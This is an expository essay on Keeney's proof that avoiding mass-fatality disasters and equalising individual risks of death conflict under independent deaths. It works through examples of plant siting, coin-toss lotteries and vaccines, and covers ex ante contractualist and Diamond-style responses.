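# The conflict between avoiding mass-fatality disasters and sharing risk equally

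## Individual risk, the number of deaths, and four small examples

Many public decisions change people's chances of dying. When a government chooses a site for a chemical works or a stretch of road to rebuild, each option leaves some people safer and others less safe. Risk analysts and welfare economists who study these choices start from the aim of keeping deaths few. Many also think that no group should bear much more of the risk than another, and that a society should avoid disasters that kill a great many people at once.

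The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a planner who ranks policies only by the number of deaths cannot aim both to avoid mass-fatality disasters and to share risk equally when one person's death is independent of another's. The proof does not show which aim should take priority.

### Risks to persons and numbers of deaths

A person's *individual risk*, written *p*, is their probability of dying from a given hazard, usually over a fixed period such as a year. The sum of everyone's individual risks is the *expected deaths*, the average number of deaths over many repetitions of the same situation. This sum is the same whether or not the deaths are correlated.

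Two options can have the same expected number of deaths but different chances of killing everyone at risk. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, give the example of the US President and Vice President, who do not travel together. Suppose each flight independently has probability *p* of crashing. If the two share a plane, both die with probability *p* and otherwise neither does. If they take separate planes, both die with probability *p*², and exactly one dies with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Expected deaths are 2*p* either way. If *p* is one in a thousand, taking separate planes cuts the chance of losing both from one in a thousand to one in a million, but almost doubles the chance of losing at least one.

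The *distribution of the number of deaths* is the full list of probabilities of no deaths, one death, two deaths and so on. Rheinberger and Treich base their account of catastrophe on this distribution alone. They do not consider who the victims are, or whether they die from one cause, in one place or at one time. "Catastrophe" is therefore a technical word in this literature, and it can apply to two people.

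How a risk is shared also affects the distribution of the number of deaths. *Murdering Statistical Lives* (Linnerooth, 1982) compares two groups of ten people. In the first, two people each face a 0.10 risk of death; in the second, four people each face a 0.05 risk. The others face no risk. Expected deaths are 0.2 in both groups. If the deaths are independent, the chance of two or more deaths is 1% in the first group and about 1.4% in the second, where three or four people could die.

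### Utility over the number of deaths

To rank distributions, a planner needs a way to score how bad each possible death toll is. The standard tool is *expected utility*. The planner gives every number of deaths a score, with fewer deaths scoring higher, multiplies each score by the probability of that number, and adds up the results. Keeney developed a detailed model of this kind in *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* (1980), with separate scores for the direct impact of deaths on the people concerned and their indirect impact on society.

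The conflict depends on the shape of the scoring function. With two people, if we score no deaths as 1 and two deaths as 0, the only remaining choice is the score for one death.

Suppose no deaths score 1 and two deaths score 0. If one death scores 0.5, each death lowers the score equally, and the planner cares only about expected deaths. If one death scores 0.7, the first death lowers the score by 0.3 and the second by 0.7. The planner then prefers one certain death (0.7) to an even chance of none or two (0.5). A function of this shape is *concave*, or *risk-averse*, meaning that it scores the average outcome above the gamble. If one death scores 0.3, the first death lowers the score by 0.7 and the second by 0.3, so the planner prefers the gamble (0.5) to the certain death (0.3). Such a function is *convex*, or *risk-prone*.

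Some authors score the harm instead of the utility, which reverses the curvature. For example, Rheinberger and Treich discuss a disutility of *d*^γ for *d* deaths. An exponent γ above 1 makes each further death worse than the last, so this convex function represents risk aversion.

### Fairness before and after the event

An *ex ante* judgement evaluates a situation before the event, by each person's chances. An *ex post* judgement evaluates it after the event, by who actually lives and dies. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, make the same distinction between the fairness of the process and the fairness of the resulting deaths.

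In formal work, the difference is the order of two calculations, as *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2012) explains. An ex ante planner first works out each person's expected well-being and then combines these figures across people. An ex post planner first combines well-being across people within each possible outcome and then averages over the outcomes. If the planner simply adds up well-being, the order makes no difference. It matters when the planner gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, because someone with a one-in-two chance of dying is moderately badly off before the event and either dead or perfectly well after it.

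*Risk equity* is the preference for more equal individual risks when expected deaths stay the same. The basic step towards equality is an *equalising transfer*, which economists also call a Pigou-Dalton transfer. It moves some probability of death from a person at higher risk to a person at lower risk without reversing their order. For example, it could change risks of 0.10 and 0 into 0.07 and 0.03. Risk equity is an ex ante idea because it concerns only chances.

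*Catastrophe aversion* is the preference for a less spread-out distribution of the number of deaths when expected deaths stay the same. Rheinberger and Treich call one distribution more spread out, or more catastrophic, than another with the same expected deaths if no concave utility function ranks it higher. A larger variance is necessary but not sufficient for a distribution to be more catastrophic, and some pairs cannot be ranked this way. Keeney's *catastrophe avoidance* is narrower and covers only gambles with two possible results, one of which is that nobody dies.

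### The four cases

Let Ann and Bob face a hazard with one expected death between them. The hazard can take at least four forms:

- *Named victim*: Ann dies for certain and Bob lives.
- *Drawn lot*: one toss of a fair coin picks which of them dies.
- *Two coins*: each tosses a coin of their own and dies on tails.
- *One coin*: a single toss settles it for both, so that either both die or neither does.

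Rheinberger and Treich use the named victim, the drawn lot and the one coin in an example that goes back to the economist Peter Diamond (1967). The two-coins case is their separate-planes example with *p* = 1/2.

| Case | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Chance of no deaths | Chance of one death | Chance of two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drawn lot | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
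| Two coins | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| One coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In both the named victim and drawn lot examples, exactly one person is certain to die. Yet most people would see a moral difference between condemning Ann and letting a coin decide. No utility function over the number of deaths can reflect that difference, because the last three columns are the same for both examples.

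Individual risks are identical in drawn lot, two coins and one coin, so Ann has no reason to prefer any of them as far as her own survival goes. But the chance that both she and Bob die is zero in drawn lot, one quarter in two coins and one half in one coin. These chances differ because of the *dependence* between the deaths, meaning how Ann's death is linked with Bob's. For two people, a correlation coefficient measures dependence, and it is −1 for drawn lot, 0 for two coins and +1 for one coin. One coin is a case of *common fate*, in which everybody at risk lives or dies together.

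The utility scores above rank the four cases. When one death scores 0.7 (the concave function), the named victim and the drawn lot both score 0.7, two coins score 0.6 and one coin scores 0.5. When one death scores 0.3 (the convex function), the order reverses, with one coin at 0.5, two coins at 0.4, and the named victim and the drawn lot at 0.3. So a planner who wants to avoid a double death is indifferent between condemning Ann and drawing lots, and prefers either to tossing separate coins for Ann and Bob.

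The table also suggests that equalizing risks does not always widen the spread in the number of deaths. Moving from named victim to drawn lot equalizes the risks without changing the number of deaths, while moving from named victim to two coins also equalizes them but creates a one-in-four chance that both people die. Keeney's proof concerns moves like the one to two coins, because it assumes that deaths are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) centres its criticism on this limit.

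The examples need only two people, which keeps the arithmetic short. With one expected death between them, the chance of no deaths always equals the chance of two, so a single number describes the whole distribution of deaths. However, Rheinberger and Treich note that with two people, minimising the variance, minimising the worst loss and being catastrophe-averse amount to the same thing, which is not true of larger groups.

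Standard cost-benefit analysis treats all four cases alike. It multiplies expected deaths by the *value of a statistical life*, a figure derived from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. Rheinberger and Treich report that the US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million. Since every case has one expected death, removing the hazard is always worth $8 million. Rheinberger and Treich also consider a version based on what Ann and Bob would pay in each specific case. Ann, facing certain death in the named victim case, might pay anything she had, while Bob would pay nothing. This version would value that case differently from the other three, which would still share one value because Ann and Bob each face a risk of one half in all of them.

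### Siting a hazardous plant

Deciding where to put a dangerous installation often involves this kind of choice. Keeney observed in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a power plant often puts a small group at risk while a different group benefits, so fairness becomes an issue even if the total danger is small. Linnerooth describes an oil-fired plant whose budget will cover either scrubbers to clean the air or safety improvements on site. Each worker faces a higher risk than each neighbour, but the pollution reaches so many neighbours that more years of life are lost to it in total. Protecting the workers would therefore mean accepting more total harm. Linnerooth deliberately leaves out disasters with many deaths, which regulators of chemical plants have to consider.

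Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA) advises local planners on such plants. The consultation draft of its *Guidance on Technical Land-Use Planning Advice* (2026) limits the risk of death that a new plant may impose on a member of the public to one in a million a year. The HSA calculates this risk for an imaginary resident who never leaves the spot, so the result doesn't depend on how many people live nearby. If a housing estate next to the plant doubled in size, nobody's individual risk would change, but an accident might kill twice as many people. The HSA therefore also tests *societal risk*, the risk of multiple deaths, and a proposal has to pass both tests.

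The societal test starts by multiplying the yearly chance of an accident, in chances per million, by the number of people it would kill. In the HSA's example, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance that would kill 120 people scores 120. An accident ten times as likely that would kill 12 people scores the same.

Suppose, going a step beyond the HSA's illustration, that these are two possible layouts for one plant with 120 neighbours, and that the smaller accident would always kill the same 12 people, who live by the fence. With the rare, large accident, all 120 neighbours face a risk of one in a million. With the smaller, more frequent one, 12 people face a risk of ten in a million and the other 108 face none. Expected deaths are equal. A planner who cares about risk equity will choose the layout that can kill 120 people at once, and a planner who wants to avoid catastrophes will choose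 the one that concentrates the danger on 12. The deaths in this example are fully dependent, so it falls outside Keeney's proof, but the two aims still conflict.

The HSA's cap on individual risk would settle this case. The layout that exposes twelve people to a risk of ten in a million each breaks the limit for a new plant. The other layout is exactly at the limit, and the operator would have to show that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable, as the HSA requires for any total score between 100 and 10,000.

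The societal test would not have distinguished between the layouts. The HSA starts from a British criterion that an accident killing 50 people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. It draws a line of tolerable risk through that point with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Rheinberger and Treich regard only a steeper line as a sign of catastrophe aversion. On their reading, the HSA limits societal risk but gives no extra weight to deaths that occur together.

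## Keeney's 1980 proof that the two aims conflict

The HSA uses one test for individual risk and another for multiple deaths. The planner in Keeney's proof has only a utility function over the number of deaths, and wants it both to favour equal risks and to penalise disasters. Keeney proves in a few lines of algebra, considering only two people at a time, that no such function exists when deaths are independent.

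### What Keeney assumes

Keeney uses the term *public risk* for possible deaths among members of the public, and compares policies that are alike in other respects, such as the benefits each person receives. The proof rests on three assumptions. First, deaths are independent, so learning that one person has died does not change anyone else's chance of dying. Second, the planner maximises expected utility. Third, utility depends only on the number of deaths, not on who dies or what chance each person had beforehand. Utility, written *u*, falls as the number of deaths rises.

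Under these assumptions, risk equity requires the planner to prefer a policy that differs from another only by an equalising transfer of risk between two people, whatever risks everyone else faces. Bernard and colleagues report an objection by Cox (2012) that nobody can hand over a risk of death the way they can hand over income. They reply that the transfer only describes the difference between two available policies, such as two routes for the same lorries through a town.

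### Why a preference for equal risks makes the planner risk-prone

Suppose two people face risks *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *p*₁ the larger, and that exactly *k* other people die. Because the two deaths are independent, their probabilities multiply:

- neither dies with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), which leaves *k* deaths in all;
- exactly one dies with probability *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*p*₁*p*₂, which makes *k* + 1;
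- both die with probability *p*₁*p*₂, which makes *k* + 2.

Multiplying each probability by the matching utility and collecting terms gives the planner's expected utility:

*u*(*k*) + (*p*₁ + *p*₂)[*u*(*k*+1) − *u*(*k*)] + *p*₁*p*₂[*u*(*k*+2) − 2*u*(*k*+1) + *u*(*k*)]

An equalising transfer moves a probability δ from the first person to the second. The sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ stays the same, so the first two terms of the expected utility formula do not change. The product *p*₁*p*₂ becomes (*p*₁ − δ)(*p*₂ + δ), an increase of δ(*p*₁ − *p*₂ − δ). Expected utility therefore changes by this increase multiplied by the last bracket in the formula, and the planner prefers the transfer only if that bracket is positive.

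The bracket equals the utility lost when deaths go from *k* to *k* + 1, minus the utility lost when they go from *k* + 1 to *k* + 2. It is positive when the second of these deaths lowers utility by less than the first. The planner must prefer equalising transfers whatever happens to the others, including when *k* of them are certain to die and the rest are certain to live, so the bracket must be positive for that *k*. This holds for every possible *k*, so each further death must lower utility by less than the one before. The utility function must therefore be convex, or risk-prone.

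When the others' fate is uncertain, the planner averages the bracket over the possible values of *k*. If utility is strictly convex, the bracket is positive for every *k*, so its average is positive and the planner favours every equalising transfer. By the same argument, a planner with a strictly concave utility opposes every such transfer.

Bernard and colleagues use an example in which one person faces a risk of 1/2 and another an independent risk of 1/4. The chances of no deaths, one death and two deaths are 24/64, 32/64 and 8/64. If a policy gives both people a risk of 3/8, and their deaths remain independent, the chances become 25/64, 30/64 and 9/64. Expected deaths are 3/4 in both cases, but equalising the risks raises the chances of no deaths and of two deaths by 1/64 each. A planner can prefer the equal risks only if they care more about the extra chance that nobody dies than about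 the extra chance that both do.

The bracket also explains how the planner ranked the cases of Ann and Bob. Switching from the named victim to two coins raises the product of their risks from 0 to 1/4. When one death scores 0.7, the bracket is 1 − 1.4 + 0 = −0.4, so the switch lowers expected utility by 0.1. When one death scores 0.3, the bracket is +0.4, so the switch raises expected utility by 0.1.

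In the companion paper, Keeney looked for utility functions that fit various attitudes to risk equity, using power plants as the setting. The same work appeared as a technical report, *Utility functions and equity of public risk*, from Woodward-Clyde Consultants in San Francisco under a US Department of Energy contract. A simple function that favours equality halves the score with each death, so that no deaths score 1, one death 1/2, two deaths 1/4 and so on. If deaths are independent, the expected score is the product of a factor (1 − *p*/2) for each person, where *p* is that person's risk of death. Equalising any two risks without changing their sum raises the expected score.

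This function also shows how much risk of disaster a planner may have to accept for the sake of equality. A 50% chance of 1,000 deaths, and otherwise none, scores about 0.5, while two certain deaths score 0.25, so the planner would rather take that chance than lose two people for sure. A function in which each death reduces the score by 1% instead of half would be less extreme, but its curve would bend the same way.

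### Catastrophe avoidance in Keeney's sense

Keeney defined catastrophe avoidance by comparing two possible accidents, each of which would kill a known number of people if it happened. Both have the same expected number of deaths, but one is smaller and more likely. A planner who avoids catastrophes prefers that one, such as the accident that kills 12 people rather than 120 in the HSA's example.

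Setting *u*(0) = 0 changes no ranking, because it only adds a constant to every score, and it makes every other value of *u* negative. An accident that kills *x* people and has *e* expected deaths must have probability *e*/*x*, so its expected utility is *e* × *u*(*x*)/*x*. Because *e* is the same for both accidents, their ranking depends only on *u*(*x*)/*x*, the utility per death. Catastrophe avoidance requires this ratio to fall as *x* grows, so that a death in a large accident counts for more, on average, than a death in a small one.

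On a graph, *u*(*x*)/*x* is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the curve at *x*. If the curve is strictly concave, this slope falls as *x* grows, and the planner avoids catastrophes. If the curve is strictly convex, the slope rises, and the planner always prefers the rarer, larger accident. Risk equity requires a convex curve, so a planner who follows it will accept catastrophes.

The two aims contradict each other even when only two people are at risk. Risk equity then requires *u*(2) − 2*u*(1) to be positive, so *u*(2)/2 must be greater than *u*(1), but catastrophe avoidance requires *u*(2)/2 to be less than *u*(1).

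A planner with a concave utility function always avoids catastrophes in Keeney's sense, but a planner can also do so without one. Suppose one death does 1 unit of harm, two deaths do 2.5 and three do 3.9. Harm per death rises from 1 to 1.25 to 1.3, so the planner avoids catastrophes. But the second death adds 1.5 units and the third adds only 1.4, so utility, the negative of harm, is not concave throughout. Keeney's theorem therefore shows that risk equity conflicts with a fairly weak form of caution. Bernard and colleagues proved that it also conflicts with the stronger form, concavity. If risks are independent before and after an equalising transfer, no planner with a concave utility function prefers the new distribution of deaths to the old one.

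### What each assumption contributes

The proof uses independence only to set the chance that both people die equal to *p*₁*p*₂. If the deaths are not independent, a policy can equalise two people's risks without changing the chance that both die, as drawing lots between Ann and Bob does. Dependence between deaths can therefore remove the conflict, but it can also make it worse.

Under expected utility, the planner's score is a weighted average of the scores for each possible number of deaths, which is why the effect of a transfer reduces to one product and one bracket. Expected utility also prevents the planner from valuing chance for its own sake. Suppose a fair lottery decides whether Ann or Bob dies. Its score is the average of the scores for the two outcomes, so a planner who thinks those outcomes equally bad must think the lottery exactly as bad as either. Diamond had already rejected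 this implication in 1967.

Because utility depends only on the number of deaths, a concern for equality can be expressed only through the curvature of *u*. Someone who dislikes condemning a named person must, oddly, express this by caring less about the second death than about the first. Sarin (1983), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, reports John Broome's objection that Keeney's planner is indifferent between naming the victim and drawing lots. If the planner could score the distribution of individual risks separately, *u* could stay concave, and the planner would have to weigh equality against the danger of multiple deaths.

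A planner with linear utility avoids the contradiction but achieves neither aim. Linear utility makes the bracket zero and keeps *u*(*x*)/*x* constant, so the planner is indifferent between sharing and concentrating a risk, and between an accident that kills 120 people and one that is ten times as likely and kills 12. Two common indicators, the average risk per person and the expected number of deaths, are also linear in the number of deaths, and Keeney noted that they do not promote equity.

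Sarin, whose own model has a separate score for fairness, expected most planners' utility functions to be concave in the number of deaths, especially in large populations. If so, a planner with Keeney's kind of utility function would oppose every transfer of risk that made people's independent risks more equal.

### One certain death or a thousand small risks

Keeney compared the certain loss of one unidentified life in a population of *N* people with an independent 1/*N* risk of death for each person. Risk equity favours the independent risks, while catastrophe aversion favours the certain loss. For an example where the risks start out unequal, suppose that *N* is 1,000 and that one named person is sure to die while the other 999 are safe.

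If all 1,000 people instead face an independent risk of one in a thousand, the chance that nobody dies is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.368. The chance of exactly one death is also about 0.368. The chance of two or more is about 0.264, including 0.184 for exactly two, and the chance of five or more is about 0.004. The expected number of deaths is still one.

The planner's choice depends on how harm grows with the number of deaths. Let *d* deaths again do *d*^γ units of harm.

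| Harm from *d* deaths | Shape of utility | One certain death | 1,000 independent risks | Planner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*d* (γ = ½) | risk-prone | 1 | 0.773 | the independent risks |
| *d* (γ = 1) | linear | 1 | 1 | neither |
| *d*² (γ = 2) | risk-averse | 1 | 1.999 | the certain death |

If the planner measures harm by the square root of the number of deaths, the 37% chance that nobody dies outweighs the 26% chance of two or more deaths, so they prefer the shared risk to the certain death. If they use the square instead, they consider the shared risk almost twice as bad as the certain death.

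Curvature can also lead a planner to accept more deaths on average. The risk-averse planner in the table would accept one certain death, plus a chance of just under one in three of a second death, rather than spread the risk over everyone. That is about 1.33 expected deaths instead of 1. Lichtenstein and colleagues (1990), whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, concluded that a society can achieve only one of three goals: fewest deaths, risk equity and catastrophe avoidance. Keeney's theorem shows only that equity and catastrophe avoidance conflict when expected deaths are held fixed, so a planner could still minimise expected deaths first and use either of the other aims to break ties.

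The example also shows the weakness that Broome identified. If a lottery picks the victim, each of the 1,000 people already has a one-in-a-thousand risk, so switching to independent risks does not spread risk more equally. The risk-prone planner still prefers the switch, because the planner gives one certain death the same score whether or not anyone knows in advance who will die.

### How much extra spread equality causes

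Statisticians had worked out the mathematics of this conflict long before Keeney. Hoeffding's *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (1956) studied trials that each succeed or fail, with different chances of success but a fixed expected total. Its results apply directly if we read "death" for "success". For any strictly convex function of the total, the average value is highest only when all the chances are equal. Keeney's theorem goes in the opposite direction, starting from the planner's preference for equal chances and deriving that the function is convex. Bernard and colleagues note that Hoeffding, and later Karlin and Novikoff (1963), had results analogous to Keeney's.

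Hoeffding also proved that equal individual chances minimize the chance that the total falls within a given range, provided the range includes the expected total and leaves out some possible totals. With one expected death among 1,000 people, sharing the risk equally therefore minimizes both the chance of exactly one death and the chance of at most one death. This makes two or more deaths as likely as they can be when the risks are independent.

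The variance of the number of deaths is a simple measure of its spread. One person's death has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the variances of independent deaths add up, so the total variance is the expected number of deaths minus the sum of the squared individual risks. An equalising transfer lowers that sum and so raises the variance, but only slightly if the risks are small, because their squares are tiny.

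In the table, one expected death is spread over larger and larger groups within a population of 1,000. Everyone outside the exposed group faces no risk.

| Who bears the risk | Sum of squared risks | Variance of deaths | Chance of two or more deaths | Chance of three or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 people at 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 10 people at 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.264 | 0.070 |
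| 100 people at 1/100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 people at 1/1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.264 | 0.080 |

The top two rows show the named victim and the two coins, with 998 bystanders. Nearly all the extra spread appears in the first few steps, which reduce someone's very high risk. Going from 100 exposed people to 1,000 cuts the highest individual risk by a factor of ten, while raising the chance of two or more deaths by about three in a million and the variance by less than 1%. In Linnerooth's two groups of ten people, the variance is 0.18 when two people share the risk and 0.19 when four do.

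Most decisions about public hazards concern risks well below one in a hundred. At that level, a planner who cares at all about equality and can score it separately would normally find the added danger of multiple deaths too small to matter. Keeney's planner cannot make that trade-off because a concave utility function gives equality no credit, so even a trivial increase in the spread of possible death tolls counts against sharing risk equally.

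The variance formula also limits how widely the death toll from independent risks can vary. Since the sum of squares cannot be negative, the variance never exceeds expected deaths. If independent risks cause 100 expected deaths, the standard deviation is at most 10, and a year with 1,000 deaths is practically impossible. Disasters on that scale happen when deaths share a common cause, which the theorem does not cover.

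A planner can come close to satisfying both aims if they don't have to hold for every number of deaths. Suppose the first death does 10 units of harm, each death from the second to the tenth does 5, and each one after that does 20. Among 1,000 people who each face a risk of about one in a thousand, equalising risks now reduces expected harm because the second death does less harm than the first. It increases harm only if nine others die, which has a chance of about one in a million, so this planner would favour equalising. The planner would also prefer the HSA's 12-death accident to its 120-death one, because harm per death is about 8 in the first and 19 in the second. The function still violates Keeney's two conditions. If nine other people were certain to die, the planner would oppose equalising the risks of the next two. The planner would also prefer a rare accident that kills ten people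 to a likelier one that kills one.

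## The case for equal chances of death

Keeney's planner is indifferent between condemning Ann and drawing lots. On the *ex ante view* this is a mistake, because fairness depends on each person's chance of survival beforehand, and a planner should score those chances directly.

### Condemning Ann or drawing lots

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational planner must rank policies by a weighted sum of individual well-being. The best-known objection is in Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). As Epstein and Segal retell it in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), a government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. It can give the good to one of them outright or toss a fair coin. If the good is survival, the government either names the victim or draws lots.

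Harsanyi's planner, like Keeney's, has to treat the two policies as equally good because of the *independence axiom*, a condition of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, a gamble between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either outcome. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance, so he rejected the axiom for social choices.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, trace the disagreement to how the planner describes the options. If the planner lists only final outcomes, both options leave one person with the good and one without. If the planner lists each person's chance of getting the good, the outright gift is (1, 0) and the toss is (½, ½). Someone can be indifferent about who gets the good and still care how the chances are shared.

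Courts and doctors have sometimes cared about equal chances too. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Judge Baldwin, who tried the case, said the victims should have been picked by lot, because a lot puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. Only the first reason supports Diamond, since someone who thought a mere chance worthless could still want a lot to stop the crew from sparing their friends.

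*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that randomised medical trials also treat people equally before treatments are assigned and unequally afterwards. But medical ethics permits these trials only when nobody can tell in advance which treatment is better, so the fact that people accept them doesn't show that they would give up lives for equal chances.

### A score for chances

The simplest way to make the ex ante view precise is to give each person a score that depends on their chance of surviving, 1 − *p*, and add up the scores:

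*f*(1 − *p*₁) + *f*(1 − *p*₂) + … + *f*(1 − *p*ₙ)

The function *f* rises with the chance of surviving but is strictly concave, so each equal increase in that chance adds less than the one before. Bradley and Stefánsson explain Diamond's preference in this way, valuing half a chance of a good at more than half the value of the good.

If *f* is the square root, the named victim scores √0 + √1 = 1. The drawn lot, the two coins and the one coin all score √½ + √½, about 1.41. A biased lot that gives Ann a one in four chance of surviving scores 0.5 + 0.87, about 1.37, so fairer lots score higher.

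Every transfer that makes two people's risks more equal raises the total. The person at higher risk has the lower chance of surviving, where the curve is steeper, so their gain is worth more than the other person's loss. Unlike Keeney's proof, this argument does not require deaths to be independent, because it does not involve multiplying one person's risk by another's.

The number of expected deaths the planner would accept for equality depends on how sharply *f* curves. If *f* is the square root, giving Ann and Bob each a one-in-four chance of survival scores 1, the same as letting one of them die and saving the other. The planner would therefore accept up to 1.5 expected deaths to avoid condemning one person. Among 1,000 people, the planner would accept almost two expected deaths, spread equally, to avoid one certain named death. With the power 0.9 instead of the square root, the limit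 for 1,000 people falls to about 1.11.

The square root curves most near certain death and very little near certain survival. In the HSA example, one plant layout exposes 120 neighbours to a risk of one in a million each, and the other exposes 12 neighbours to a risk of ten in a million each. The square-root planner prefers the first layout because it shares the risk, but would switch to the second if sharing raised expected deaths by three parts in a million. The formula therefore fits the strong reaction to condemning Ann much better than it fits the complaint of neighbours who bear ten times the average risk. A planner who finds that tenfold gap seriously unfair needs a function that curves sharply near certain survival.

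Epstein and Segal start from axioms and derive a different formula. They assume that when society is indifferent between two policies, but some people prefer one and some the other, a fair coin toss between them is strictly better than either. They also assume that giving the first policy a one-third chance and the second a two-thirds chance is as good as the reverse. Together with some standard conditions, these assumptions yield a quadratic function of people's expected well-being. One symmetric version squares the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance across people. It also ranks choosing a victim by lot above having a victim who is known in advance.

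### Justifying a risk to each person

One explanation of why chances should matter morally comes from *contractualism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is right if the agent can justify it to each person it affects. People may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints never add up to outweigh one large one. A contractualist will save one person's life rather than cure any number of mild headaches.

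This is clear enough when everyone knows who will be hurt, but most policies only impose risks. Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) develops *ex ante contractualism*, which measures a complaint by the harm multiplied by its probability. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) sets out Frick's main example before criticising the theory. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of three vaccines.

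| Vaccine | Effect | Strongest complaint before the event | Strongest complaint after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child lives, with one leg paralysed | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| 2 | Each child has an independent 0.1% chance of dying and is otherwise unharmed | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 1,000 identified children die and the rest are unharmed | Certain death | Death |

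A contractualist who considers complaints after the event chooses Vaccine 1 and is probably indifferent between the other two, since at least one child will almost certainly die with either. Frick ranks Vaccine 2 first, then 1, then 3. He distinguishes knowing that someone will die from knowing of a particular person that they will die.

He argues mainly by considering one child at a time. Suppose full health scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 then gives the child 8, and Vaccine 2 gives an expected 9.99. Anyone who cared only about this child would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true of each of the million children. A planner who picks Vaccine 2 can tell every child, including those who later die, that it was the best choice for them when the planner had to decide. Scanlon, who had earlier judged policies by their outcomes, has since changed his position and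 credited Frick's work.

For Ann and Bob, this theory gives the same ranking as the square-root formula. Condemning Ann leaves her with a complaint against certain death, and in the other three cases nobody has a complaint more than half as strong. But the theory and the formula can rank other cases differently, because contractualists do not add complaints together.

In another of Frick's examples, a miner named Jones will die unless his employer pays for a rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because his claim is far stronger than any single future miner's. By the square-root formula, rescuing Jones adds 1 and the safety work adds about 1.01, so the planner narrowly prefers the safety work. With 1,000 future miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average,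 but Frick's theory still implies rescuing Jones. Frick concedes that this goes too far and that contractualism must be supplemented here by a concern for the total loss of life. The formula already includes such a concern, since the safety work now adds about 10.1 against Jones's 1.

The concession relates to an older worry about contractualism. According to *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), contractualists who consider actual outcomes can hardly justify the risks of most public policy, while those who consider only expected outcomes may end up recommending ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Frick avoids recommending cost-benefit analysis by refusing to add up claims, and the square-root planner avoids it by giving extra weight to people at high risk.

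### After the coin has fallen

Suppose the planner tosses the coin and Ann loses. Ann is now a named victim, which scores 1, while a second toss would score 1.41. If the higher score justified the first toss, it seems to justify a second, and the planner may never reach a decision. A planner who adds up survival chances avoids this problem because every case scores 1. Myerson (1981) proved a related general result in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. If a rule meets a linearity condition and never passes up a benefit to everyone, it must be utilitarian. He interpreted the linearity condition in terms of judging welfare before or after uncertainty is resolved.

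Epstein and Segal reply that Ann and Bob no longer have equal claims after the toss, because each has already had a fair chance. The planner should score the whole procedure. If the planner accepts the result when Bob loses but tosses again when Ann loses, Ann's overall chance of surviving is three quarters and Bob's is one quarter. That scores 1.37, less than a single toss, so the planner should let the first result stand. Bradley and Stefánsson agree, and add that going back on the toss would take away part of the benefit of the fair chance.

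The reply rejects the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, which decision theorists call *consequentialism* in this context. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, had already defended rejecting this principle for individuals whose preferences violate the independence axiom. Epstein and Segal think the case is stronger for a society, which has reason to respect its own procedures and would lose credibility if it kept overturning them.

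In another of their examples, sticking to the plan leaves the loser worse off. Two people are competing for one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and there are two units of money to share. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. Welfare is the product of their two scores. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each can expect 7. Once someone has won, applying the same formula again would give all the money to the loser, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. A planner who keeps to the plan still gives each person one unit.

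*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* similarly argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. They can reply that a plan should promise compensation whenever doing so improves everyone's prospects, as insurance often does. In the health example, promising compensation would worsen everyone's prospects, to an expected 6.5 each. Anyone who still thinks the loser should get the money is judging by how people actually end up.

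Harsanyi asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the lottery of birth, which has already distributed people's genes and circumstances at random. If a rule drafts whoever has green eyes, for example, then before birth everyone had a chance of being drafted. Epstein and Segal answer that their axioms favour randomising without requiring an artificial lottery. Whether a new lottery is needed depends on whether society still regards the options as equally good. Epstein and Segal's model does not specify when to start counting chances. This is a serious gap, because a planner who may start counting before people are born can present almost any named victim as the loser of a fair lottery.

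### When someone could find out who is vulnerable

Chances also change when people learn more. Suppose a hidden gene makes exactly one of Ann and Bob fatally vulnerable to a pollutant, and nobody knows which. Each has a one-half chance of surviving, so releasing the pollutant scores 1.41. A blood test would show which one is vulnerable and cut the score to 1, without changing the pollutant or their bodies.

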